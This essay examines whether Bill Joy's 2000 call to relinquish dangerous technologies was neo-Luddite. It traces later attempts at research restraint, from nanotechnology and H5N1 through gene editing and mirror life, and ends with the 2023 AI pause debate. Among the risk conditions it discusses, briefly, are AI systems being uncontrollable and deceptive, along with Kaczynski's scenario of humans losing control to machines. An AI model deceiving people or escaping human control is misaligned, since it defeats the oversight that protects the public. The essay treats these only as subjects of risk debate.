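On 11 March 1811, troops in the English textile town of Nottingham broke up a crowd demanding more work and better wages. That night, workers smashed textile machines in a nearby village. The attacks spread across about 70 miles of England and continued in waves until 1816, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*. The government sent thousands of soldiers, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. When about 2,000 people mobbed a mill near Manchester in April 1812, the owner's men killed at least three of them. Luddites in Yorkshire murdered another mill owner. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men in a week, as the historian Matthew Smith recounts in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*.

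Many Luddites were skilled machine operators, and the stocking frame, a knitting machine they often attacked, was already more than 200 years old. Kevin Binfield, who edited a collection of their writings, told the Smithsonian that they "were totally fine with machines". In his view, they attacked manufacturers who used machines to get around standard labour practices, and wanted trained workers on decent wages to run the machines and make good cloth.

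A review in American Scientist explains that other historians think the Luddites hated the machines themselves. But strikes and collective bargaining were illegal, so breaking an owner's most exposed property was one of the few ways to put pressure on him. Each view may be right about different trades. A Nottingham knitter earned his living on a frame, while a Yorkshire cropper, who finished cloth by hand, faced a new machine that did his whole job.

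The Luddites contested the use of machines that had already cost them money. Joy wanted to prevent the creation of machines that nobody had built yet, and he wrote very little about wages.

### The revival of 1990

Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, had studied people injured by asbestos, pesticides, radiation and birth-control devices. In *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), she wrote that neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology", but she proposed dismantling nuclear, chemical, electromagnetic and computer technologies, genetic engineering, and television. She wanted to replace them with solar, wind and water power, organic farming, and tools that their users could understand and control. She believed that designers had built the existing technologies to serve powerful interests, so she did not think better owners would make them acceptable.

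The writer Kirkpatrick Sale defined neo-Luddites much more broadly in a text that Crow's Nest Distribution reprinted as *The Neo-Luddites*. He included groups of asbestos victims, opponents of nuclear power, Indian labourers who had lost their work to mechanical coal loaders, and a woman who attacked a missile-system computer with a crowbar in 1987. He also included the campaign against the North American Free Trade Agreement, a campaign that two-thirds of the public supported in some polls. By this definition, Joy and most Americans would be neo-Luddites.

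Kaczynski's bombings then damaged the name's reputation. The FBI sent his manifesto to Sale, among other academics, and Sale found it woodenly written and badly argued. Yet he wrote in *The Nation* in 1995 that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views", as Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* reported. Three years later, *Books and Culture* observed that the word was still hard to separate from violence.

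### A passage by the Unabomber

Joy made it easy for his critics to accuse him of neo-Luddism. Near the start of his essay, he quotes a long passage he found in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge". Kurzweil's readers learned that Kaczynski had written it only when they turned the page. The heading was evidently Kurzweil's, because Smith points out that Kaczynski's manifesto does not mention the Luddites.

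In the passage, Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two outcomes. In the first, people leave more and more decisions to the machines because the machines decide better. Eventually people no longer understand how to keep society running, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. In the second, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. The elite might exterminate everyone else if it were ruthless. If it were kind, it would feed them and give them hobbies, but they would be about as free as domestic animals.

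Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. One of Kaczynski's bombs had seriously injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. But he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage", and he rightly thought calling its author a Luddite was not enough to dismiss it, since Kaczynski's crimes have no bearing on whether his forecast is accurate.

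Joy could have left out Kaczynski's passage without weakening his case for relinquishment. In it, Kaczynski was writing about dependence on machines and the power of an elite. He did not mention self-replication or a small group releasing a plague, the dangers that led Joy to his proposal.

Kurzweil borrowed a more radical idea from Kaczynski, that the good and bad parts of technology are too entangled to separate. Kaczynski had concluded from it that industrial society could not be reformed. Joy's proposal makes sense only if people can give up some technologies and keep others, so on this point Joy was further from Kaczynski than Kurzweil was.

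The publisher of *Technological Slavery*, a collection of Kaczynski's writings, later printed Joy's remarks as evidence of Joy's "regard" for those writings. It cut the sentence about murder and insanity and replaced "this single passage" with a phrase that refers to Kaczynski's writing in general.

### Three tests

One way to judge the charge of neo-Luddism is to ask what a person objects to, whether they admit the technology does any good, and whether they still build technology themselves.

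| | Main objection | Admitted benefits? | Went on building or using technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites of 1811–1816 | Lower wages, loss of skilled work and poor-quality goods | Yes, in Binfield's view | Many worked with machines |
| Glendinning | Harm to health and communities, and the outlook behind modern technology | Hardly any for the six kinds she listed | Wanted people to develop alternatives |
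| Kaczynski | The whole industrial system | Yes, for medicine, but he rejected the system anyway | Built bombs |
| Joy | Mass death or extinction | Yes | Yes |

Joy objected mainly to specific catastrophic risks, but towards the end of his essay he also criticises the "culture of perpetual economic growth" and writes that there is a limit to people's material needs. Glendinning similarly rejected the belief that buying more things makes people fulfilled. But Joy called growth largely a blessing, and people have just as much reason to fear an engineered plague whether or not they share his view of consumption.

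Joy wrote that the Industrial Revolution had "immeasurably improved everyone's life", and he expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to lengthen lives and treat most diseases. When a New York Times headline warned that "the Luddites" might stop engineered rice, he defended his friends Amory and Hunter Lovins, who had written about the dangers of engineered crops, against the label. But acknowledging technology's benefits does not prove that someone isn't a neo-Luddite. The historian Theodore Roszak called himself one in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, while admitting that he loved films and electricity and admired the genius behind his word processor.

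For the third test, Joy offered his own career in computing and concluded, "I am not a Luddite." In 2000 this was weaker evidence than he thought, because he was not asking anyone to give up the kind of software he had written, such as text editors. He added that he would be morally obliged to stop his work if he came to believe that more reliable software made the world more dangerous, but what he did next is better evidence.

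### Joy as an investor

Joy signed a contract for a book on the same dangers and moved into a New York hotel, where he filled one room with books on plague and similar subjects. He was in the city on 11 September 2001, and he eventually abandoned the book. He explained what he had done since in a February 2006 TED talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*.

About a year earlier Joy had joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. The firm had just raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparation, half as much as its previous fund, and had set aside another $100 million for environmental technologies. Joy wanted new antiviral drugs, rapid tests and vaccines that companies could make quickly. He was also enthusiastic about carbon nanotubes, and predicted that by 2020 a computer as good as the best $1,000 machine of 2006 would cost $10.

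So he was helping to fund work in biotechnology and on nanoscale materials, although a nanotube is nothing like an assembler. He was also funding defences against disease, and in 2000 he had said that such defences would be at least as dangerous as the threat.

But he told the audience that society still had to restrict access to some information, and that more technology could not solve the problem of managing technology. In a New Scientist interview, *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), he gave the gene sequences of dangerous germs as his main example, and said that handling such information differently would greatly reduce the risk with little harm to innovation. By then he did not expect humanity to die out within the century, though he thought it could make "a pretty big mess".

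This demand was narrower than the one in his 2000 essay, where he had wanted scientists to stop pursuing certain knowledge. He now mainly wanted to control who could read their findings. He also suggested that a company should be able to sell a new drug without a regulator's approval if it could convince an actuary that the drug was safe. Max More would probably have liked that idea better than Glendinning would.

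Danaylov saw the TED talk as a move from pessimism to cautious optimism. Joy has since also invested in an AI company, which he advises without pay, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *50 Years of Advancements*, a notice for a talk he gave on the history of computing. It would be odd for someone who hated technology to spend his later career financing it, but his investments don't prove what he meant in 2000, since he may have changed his mind or invested inconsistently with his views.

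### How much would be left?

A critic could accept all of this and still call the proposal neo-Luddite because of its effects. Genetics covers much of medicine and farming, robotics in Joy's sense includes a large part of computing, and nanotechnology in the loose sense includes ever smaller computer chips. Giving up all three would stop most of the technical progress expected in 2000, whatever people's reasons for doing so. Two of the six technologies on Glendinning's list, genetic engineering and computers, overlap heavily with Joy's three fields.

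Joy's words support this reading. He wrote that these technologies "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses", which makes it hard to see how a country could give up the harmful uses and keep the beneficial ones. He never listed the technologies he wanted given up, so a worried government could have applied his proposal to almost any of them.

This is a fair criticism of broad relinquishment, and Joy's vagueness was partly to blame for it. It is much weaker against his 2006 position, since withholding the genome of a deadly virus leaves nearly all of biology open. It also depends on the claim that good and bad uses are hard to separate.

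Calling relinquishment "neo-Luddite" adds nothing to the criticism of it, even where that criticism succeeds. The objection is that people would give up too much. Whether they would depends on how much they would lose and how likely the disaster is that relinquishment is meant to prevent.

### The label today

The American writer James Pethokoukis used newer labels in his 2024 essay *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*. "Up Wing" people favour rapid growth and calculated risks, while "Down Wing" people dwell on the dangers of innovation. He called Joy's essay "apocalyptically Down Wing" and grouped it with Kaczynski's manifesto as a favourite text of conspiracy theorists. He did not use the word "Luddite", but his labels have a similar drawback because they put Joy, a venture capitalist, on the same side as Kaczynski, who wanted to end industrial society.

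Pethokoukis also quoted Eli Dourado's estimate that if advanced nanotechnology had even a 1 percent chance of doubling the world economy, getting it a year sooner would be worth about a trillion dollars. That is roughly 1 percent of a year's world output, and it leaves out the chance of disaster. A 1 percent chance of losing one year's output would cancel the gain, and Joy feared a far larger loss.

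Critics have applied the word "Luddite" to people who build AI. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about artificial intelligence, and it counted Elon Musk among them. In September 2026 Musk joined Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI in asking the industry to slow down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force.

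Other opponents attacked the executives' character or motives. Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) said that Amodei must be the most annoying chief executive in the country. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that the investor David Sacks portrayed the alarm as a political ploy and suggested that someone had orchestrated a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Such suspicion is easier to sustain against the head of an AI company than a charge of hostility to technology.

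Richard Seymour attacked the same kind of warning from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argued that when insiders say AI could wipe out humanity, they are advertising the importance of their own work and distracting people from the damage AI already does. Like the original Luddites, he objects to the technology's social effects. If both Seymour and Amodei are called Luddites, a reader learns very little about what either of them wants.

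Some critics of technology now proudly call themselves Luddites. Glendinning wrote *a book-blog mired in irony* for the two-hundredth anniversary of the uprising and called its first chapter "I am a Luddite". Smith argues that sceptics can share the Luddites' concern for skilled work, community and a living wage without breaking machines. Joy said almost nothing about these matters, so people who use the name in this sense would have little reason to call him a Luddite.

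## What has happened since 2000 to the feared technologies and to attempts at restraint?

In April 2000 Joy wrote that the "enabling breakthrough to assemblers" was quite likely within twenty years, and that advances in computing seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. Among his critics, Max More put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, and Kurzweil expected broad bans to drive research underground. Scientists and governments have since tried several times to restrict particular kinds of research, so there is now some evidence about both sides' predictions.

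### Assemblers, computers and germs

Nobody has built an assembler. Molecular electronics had brought Joy back to the subject in 1999, and he expected it to become "enormously lucrative" by 2010. It did not, because chip makers kept shrinking silicon transistors instead. The nanotechnology on sale in 2026 still consists mainly of materials, coatings, chip parts and medicines, such as the tiny fat particles that carry the RNA in some COVID-19 vaccines.

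Joy forecast a breakthrough rather than a finished machine, which makes his prediction easier to defend. Drexler's 1981 plan began with engineered proteins, and biologists can now design new proteins on a computer. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Anyone who counts it as the first step towards assemblers could argue that Joy was nearly right. But nobody has taken the next step, in which the proteins build better machines, and most protein designers are looking for drugs or enzymes.

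His estimate of computing power has proved more accurate. He expected a millionfold gain by 2030, which at a steady rate means about 100,000-fold after 25 years. A high-end graphics card of 2025 does roughly 100 trillion calculations a second, about 25,000 times the theoretical peak of a fast desktop processor of 2000. The gap closes if we count the less precise arithmetic that AI programs mostly use, though a graphics card is more specialised than a desktop processor.

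In *Letters to the Editor*, printed in Wired in July 2000, the robotics student Davies (2000) questioned whether more computing power would bring intelligence. He objected that much advanced AI research did not even tax the computers of the day, and he thought the bottleneck was understanding how intelligence works. Since then, most progress in AI has come from training very large neural networks on huge amounts of data, with only a partial understanding of how the resulting programs work. This took new methods as well as faster chips, but Joy's reliance on computing power now looks more reasonable than it did to Davies.

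By the end of 2026, AI programs can hold conversations, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Robots have advanced much less, and none can do the range of physical jobs that an ordinary person can. Joy thought it was "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to one that makes copies of itself. Copying an AI program is easy for anyone with the file and enough computers, but the step is still very large for robots, none of which can build another without a factory and a supply chain.

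Joy gave no date for genetics. Laboratories have been able to change DNA cheaply since the gene-editing tool CRISPR appeared in 2012, and in late 2023 regulators approved the first treatment based on it, for inherited blood diseases. As far as anyone knows, nobody has released an engineered plague like the one Joy feared. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and its origin is still disputed. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report from 虎嗅网 on American research rules, recounts that some people think scientists altered the virus, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals.

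### A moratorium that nobody joined

According to Khushf, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama soon joined Joy in calling for a moratorium on nanotechnology. The ETC Group, an environmental organisation that had helped keep engineered crops out of Europe, wanted the research halted altogether. Greenpeace was more sceptical that assemblers were possible.

In a January 2003 report, the ETC Group made a narrower formal demand, that governments stop the commercial production of new nanomaterials until somebody had assessed their effects on health and the environment. Its concern, which had little to do with gray goo, was that very small particles, such as those in some sunscreens, might harm cells in ways that larger particles of the same substance do not.

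The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their July 2004 report found no evidence that self-replicating machines would be developed in the foreseeable future, and it rejected a moratorium. It recommended that regulators treat substances in the form of nanoparticles as new chemicals, and that companies avoid releasing loose nanoparticles into the environment as far as possible until more was known about them.

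No government imposed the moratorium, and American spending on nanotechnology was due to rise by about a tenth, to $849 million, in the year after the ETC Group's report. The reply from the Royal Society and its partner was close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, because it restricted only one use of one kind of material. Hardly anyone had been trying to build an assembler, so the absence of assemblers does not count as a success for any kind of relinquishment.

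### The genome of the 1918 virus

The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people. In October 2005 scientists reported in *Science* that they had reconstructed the virus, and a paper in *Nature* completed the publication of its genome. The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* reported that Kurzweil wanted the authorities to take the sequence off the web and block any further publication. In the New York Times on 17 October, he and Joy compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction, called for international agreement on limiting such publications, and proposed a defence programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

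Both men had moved since 2000. Kurzweil was now asking scientists to withhold knowledge, and Joy was asking for a very large defence programme.

Nobody did what they asked. The US government's biosecurity advisers had reviewed the *Science* paper beforehand and supported its publication, and the sequence is still public. The demand also came late, because researchers had been publishing the genome in instalments since the 1990s and copies were already on computers around the world. This illustrates the difficulty Joy pointed out in 2000, when he wrote that ideas cannot go back in a box.

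As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has used the genome in the 21 years since it was published. This is only weak evidence that the scientists were right to publish it, because Joy and Kurzweil feared a single catastrophe rather than frequent small ones.

In July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for recreating any extinct germ. Research on extinct viruses such as the 1918 flu strain already needed special review under an earlier American policy, according to The Dispatch. The strain's genome is still publicly available.

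### Pausing work on bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people in influenza research. On 20 January 2012 the two men and colleagues around the world announced a voluntary sixty-day pause. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), the pause covered research likely to produce H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and experiments on the strains that already did.

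Before the H5N1 pause, biomedical research in the United States had been suspended only once, when some recombinant DNA work stopped from 1974 to 1976, according to Grady (2012) in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*. The organisers partly modelled the H5N1 pause on that moratorium, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

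Agreement was easier because the group was small. TheBlaze's *scientists put controversial research with deadly lab bred bird flu on hold* (2012) quotes Anthony Fauci, then head of the main US infectious-disease institute, as saying, "There aren't a lot of people who are doing that." He expected most of them to sign. The pledge carried no penalty, so a researcher who broke it mainly risked angering colleagues and perhaps funders.

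The researchers extended the pause so that governments could review their safety rules. By October several of them wanted to end it. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, wrote that the conditions for resuming had been met in some countries and that the work was essential for preparing for a pandemic. In January 2013 the group declared the pause over. It had lasted a year, although according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* it was originally meant to last sixty days.

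The pause held in the sense that nobody reported a breach. But the researchers who had stopped also decided when to start again, and they had never accepted that the experiments were too dangerous to do. They did not give up the knowledge either. The journals had planned to leave out details of the two original studies but published both in full in the spring and early summer of 2012, during the pause.

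### When governments stop paying

The US government imposed the next American pause in autumn 2014, when it stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. People often call such experiments gain-of-function research, although the term also covers other research that gives an organism a new trait, most of which is harmless. The government lifted the pause in 2017 and replaced it with a review of each proposal.

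It is unclear how well the pause held. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told the journalist Joe Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism* that many results came out as soon as it ended, as if work had "continued in the background". That could have happened without anyone breaking the rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had exempted ten of the 21 projects it first stopped, some of the papers may have described older experiments, and scientists with private or foreign money were free to carry on.

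In May 2025 the White House ordered stricter controls on gain-of-function research, and the NIH began suspending grants in June. Reason (2025) reported that the NIH had stopped 40 experiments by July, and that even critics of gain-of-function research attacked the choice of experiments because some of the bacteria and fungi involved posed minimal risk to the public. According to 虎嗅网, about half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

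A permanent policy followed more than a year later. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding experiments that could seriously harm society and that aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of any of seven results. These include making a germ more transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection, and recreating an extinct germ. If an experiment only might produce such a result, a new independent body must review it first. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

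The rules are enforced through federal funding. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the rules, and the reviewers may check up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. After a false answer, a scientist or university can lose federal funding for up to five years. This is a serious threat to an American university, but not to a laboratory that takes no federal money. Stopping privately funded work would require a new law, though institutions that receive federal money must report any such work on their premises.

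The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research, so a scientist may use federal money to design a dangerous germ on a computer but not to make it. Joy would have objected that the finished design is the dangerous part.

Scientists disagree about whether the rules are workable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, thought officials might apply them in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease.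 Agencies were due to issue detailed guidance in mid-November 2026, and the 2025 suspensions stay in force until both the guidance and the review body are in place.

It is unclear how much the public would lose if these experiments stopped. GAO found that scientists had learned from them how germs infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how much they had contributed to vaccines or drugs. Its evidence on that question was thin, consisting of eleven publications (seven of them commentaries), some policy reports and interviews with eight experts. If the benefits are as doubtful as this suggests, the public would lose little from a narrow ban, but more from one that also stops work on tuberculosis.

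### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. At an international summit in 2015, scientists agreed that it would be irresponsible to try this until it was safe and society broadly approved. Many countries already had laws against it, and by 2020 about 75 prohibited it and none expressly allowed it.

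In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child was born the next year. He had hoped to make the children resistant to HIV, which the twins' father carried, although doctors already had reliable ways to stop a father from passing on the virus. According to Zadeh, he had expected a Nobel Prize, but he went to prison for three years, and two colleagues received somewhat lighter sentences. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

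One team broke the rule, and nobody has admitted to doing so since. This record is more impressive than the record on bird flu, because the tools are cheap and many fertility clinics have the necessary skills. It probably helps that most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease lose little, since they can have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing one without it. It probably also helps that an edited baby is hard to keep secret if the scientist wants credit, as He Jiankui did.

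The norm is under more pressure from business. In May 2025 three scientific societies for gene and cell therapy, including the main American and European ones, called for a ten-year international moratorium. The same year an American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether doctors could edit embryos safely. The company said it would not rush to produce a baby, but its investors presumably hope the prohibition will end.

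He's case also resolves part of the dispute between Joy and his critics. Nearly every scientist in the field kept to the norm, but this did not stop one who was determined to break it. The harm was limited to three children and their families. If he had been working on a germ that could spread, the other scientists' restraint would not have limited the harm.

### Bacteria built in reverse

A mirror bacterium is the closest thing to gray goo that scientists now take seriously. Many molecules come in two forms that are reflections of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the opposite. None exists, and according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, some scientists think one is more than ten years away.

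On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They argued that immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules and might miss a mirror bacterium entirely. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it, but it could still grow slowly on nutrients that have no handedness, and that would be enough for it to spread if little killed it.

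Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thinks the warning gives too little weight to hunger and competition. He told Zadeh that a mirror organism would do badly in our world, because natural organisms would fight it fiercely and it could not use the same food. The disagreement is about whether scarce food would matter more than the lack of enemies, and nobody can settle it by experiment without making the organism. Brown and Duguid raised a similar objection to artificial replicators in 2000, when it was stronger because nobody had described in comparable detail how an assembler would live outdoors.

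Some of the people who issued the warning had been trying to create mirror life themselves. In 2019 a team including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota won research grants of around $4 million to work towards it. By 2024 the team's members had become aware of the danger, though Adamala said the change of mind was very gradual. She now argues against making a mirror cell. This is about as close as scientists have come to what Joy proposed, since they gave up funded work before making a discovery because they feared where it would lead.

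The signatories did not want to stop research on mirror molecules that are not alive, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down. It is hard to decide where such research should stop. At Westlake University in China, Ting Zhu has spent a decade working towards a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. It could help chemists find new drugs, but John Glass, one of the leading signatories, thinks it would also bring mirror life much closer. Zhu has warned against hasty bans.

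The campaign has made progress without yet producing a binding international rule:

- By April 2025, 96 experts from more than twenty countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent mirror life. Scientists met in Paris in June and later in Manchester.
- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium, and two funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for work aimed at making mirror organisms, as ECOticias reported.
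- In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger action by governments.
- In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for clear red lines. They also warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, according to BBC Science Focus.
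- The American policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. Many of the scientists planned to meet again in Singapore that September.

The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported that the signatories did not believe anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, pointed out that some laboratories had declared that their goal was to make a viable mirror cell, and that others might try because they rejected the warnings or thought they could control the risk.

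Kalra and colleagues' strategy contradicts More's in almost every respect. More had called partial relinquishment unilateral disarmament, but they want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. They regard secrecy as impossible and dangerous, and put cooperation with China first. More had wanted people to learn by acting, but they expect little from adjusting the rules as experience accumulates, since there would be few early warnings and by the first successful experiment it might already be too late.

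The difference comes from the technology. A country's own mirror bacteria would not protect it against anyone else's, so it gives up no defence by renouncing them. Renouncing faster vaccines or better software would weaken its defences, and More's argument is strongest for these technologies.

Alexander Titus, a member of an American commission on biotechnology, raised an objection similar to More's. He called mirror life a distraction from real and measurable biological threats, and feared that biosecurity experts would come to look like the boy who cried wolf. Ellington asked why money and attention should not go to ordinary pandemics first. The answer depends partly on cost, and so far restraint has required some conferences, reports and abandoned grants, which is very little compared with what governments spend on known diseases.

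### When restraint has lasted

| Case | Who refrained | How long | Enforcement | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology moratorium, 2003 | Nobody | It never began | None | No |
| Withholding the 1918 genome, 2005 | Nobody | It never began | None | No |
| Bird-flu pause, 2012 | Leading influenza researchers | A year instead of sixty days | Reputation | Yes, until they ended it |
| US funding pause, 2014 | Scientists with federal grants for certain viruses | Three years | Loss of funding | Mostly, as far as anyone can tell |
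| US suspensions and ban, 2025 and 2026 | Federally funded scientists | Since June 2025 | Loss of funding for up to five years | Too early to say |
| Heritable genome editing | Nearly all scientists and clinics | More than ten years | National laws and professional norms | One known breach |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | The scientists known to have pursued them | Two years | Funders' refusals and reputation | So far, but nobody could make one yet |

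Scientists have given up research, sometimes at their own expense, so the claim that nobody can do so is wrong. A government can also stop much of the work it pays for. But nobody in the table gave up a whole field, or anything that was already making a lot of money.

Restraint seems to depend most on what people stand to lose. Influenza researchers thought their experiments essential and resumed them as soon as they could. Scientists who gave up mirror bacteria could still work with mirror molecules, and most couples can avoid passing on an inherited disease without editing an embryo. Similarly, the United States had little use for biological weapons when it gave them up in 1969. A moratorium on new nanomaterials would have hurt many companies, and none had a reason to accept it.

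A narrow scope helps mainly by keeping that loss small. It also makes clear to scientists what they may still do. The American rules of 2026 are broader than those of 2014, which named a few viruses. The dispute over tuberculosis shows how quickly a broader rule loses the support of people who favour control in principle.

The bird-flu pause was easy to arrange because so few laboratories could do the work that nearly everyone concerned could sign one letter. Restraint can also hold in a larger group, as the norm against edited babies mostly has among thousands of clinics. The number of capable laboratories tends to grow because ordinary progress makes most techniques cheaper. A mirror bacterium that only a few leading laboratories could attempt in the 2030s might be within reach of many more by the 2050s. Lentzos told Zadeh that funders and publishers are best placed to enforce a halt, because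 scientists need both, but added that this would stop only "legitimate progress". It would not stop Joy's lone attacker, who would need neither a grant nor a publication.

These cases are also a poor sample, because people know of them only when somebody announced a pause, demanded one or got caught. A secret breach would not appear in the table, so the table may make restraint look more successful than it is. If outsiders had a 5 percent chance each year of discovering a hidden project, they would have about a 10 percent chance of finding it within two years and about an even chance within fourteen. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for fourteen years when Pasechnik defected.

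The sample also leaves out successful restraint that nobody publicized. A scientist who drops an experiment because of where it might lead has no reason to announce it. For some time before December 2024, biologists discussed mirror bacteria mostly in small private meetings. If they had stopped work and said nothing, nobody would now count it as a case of restraint.

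## How far did this exchange anticipate the argument over pausing AI?

Joy treated machine intelligence, now the technology that people most often propose to pause, as part of robotics. An AI pause is a temporary or conditional halt to developing the most capable AI systems. Several people who answered Joy or worked on the Foresight guidelines have argued against a pause, so for them the old debate continued. Most supporters of a pause came to the idea in other ways. Their reasons often resemble Joy's, but this is weak evidence that he influenced them, because anyone who considers a ban soon has to ask who might cheat and what everyone else would lose.

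### Kurzweil and More answer a new letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. Fortune (2023) reported that the signers also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but the laboratories carried on. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

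The letter listed human cloning, heritable genetic modification and gain-of-function research among the technologies that society had already paused. It did not mention Joy or nanotechnology.

In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he had not signed. He argued that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or countries that refused, and that delay would deprive people of benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy. He thought people could address the signers' worries "in a more tailored way". He had told Joy much the same in 2000, when he called giving up technology economic suicide and preferred fine-grained relinquishment. By 2023 he worked for Google, which was building models of the kind the signers wanted to stop.

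Kurzweil also complained, with some justification, that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical. The Foresight guidelines forbade designs that could copy themselves in nature, which an engineer could check for. But one AI system can be better than another at mathematics and worse at conversation, and the signers did not explain which ability would count.

Max More responded to the new alarm in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023) discusses More's list, taken from the writer Rohit Krishnan, of eight things that must all be true before AI could cause a catastrophe. The AI would have to be genuinely intelligent, able to pursue goals, able to act in the world, uncontrollable, unique, alien in its morality, self-improving and deceptive. Multiplying eight probabilities usually gives a small number. If each is 50 percent, the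 result is about 0.4 percent.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If each condition has a 90 percent probability, the result is 43 percent. The conditions are also connected, because an AI that is already intelligent, self-improving and deceptive is much more likely than other AIs to be uncontrollable. Wood objected that disaster could come by several separate routes, such as hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between AIs, so people should add risks instead of multiplying conditions. If four independent routes each carry a 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 19 percent.

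In a comment under Wood's post, More admitted he had been uneasy about multiplying, and agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks. He still thought a list of obstacles suited the scenario in which AI dooms humanity. He also denied wanting AI as quickly as possible. In his essay he had proposed measures that would slow development compared with doing nothing, including legal liability, product recalls and insurance. He and Joy favoured some of the same tools, as Joy had suggested compulsory insurance to the Foresight Institute in 2000.

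Wood and More remained further apart on regulation. Wood would let people learn from mistakes that cause local harm, but wanted a stricter approach where failure could mean global ruin, much as Taleb and colleagues did. More feared that a central department of AI would behave like America's nuclear regulator, his classic example of harmful regulation. In 2025 More returned to the singularity in two newsletter essays, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. The singularity is the idea that AI progress will one day outrun human understanding.

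### Yudkowsky's treaty

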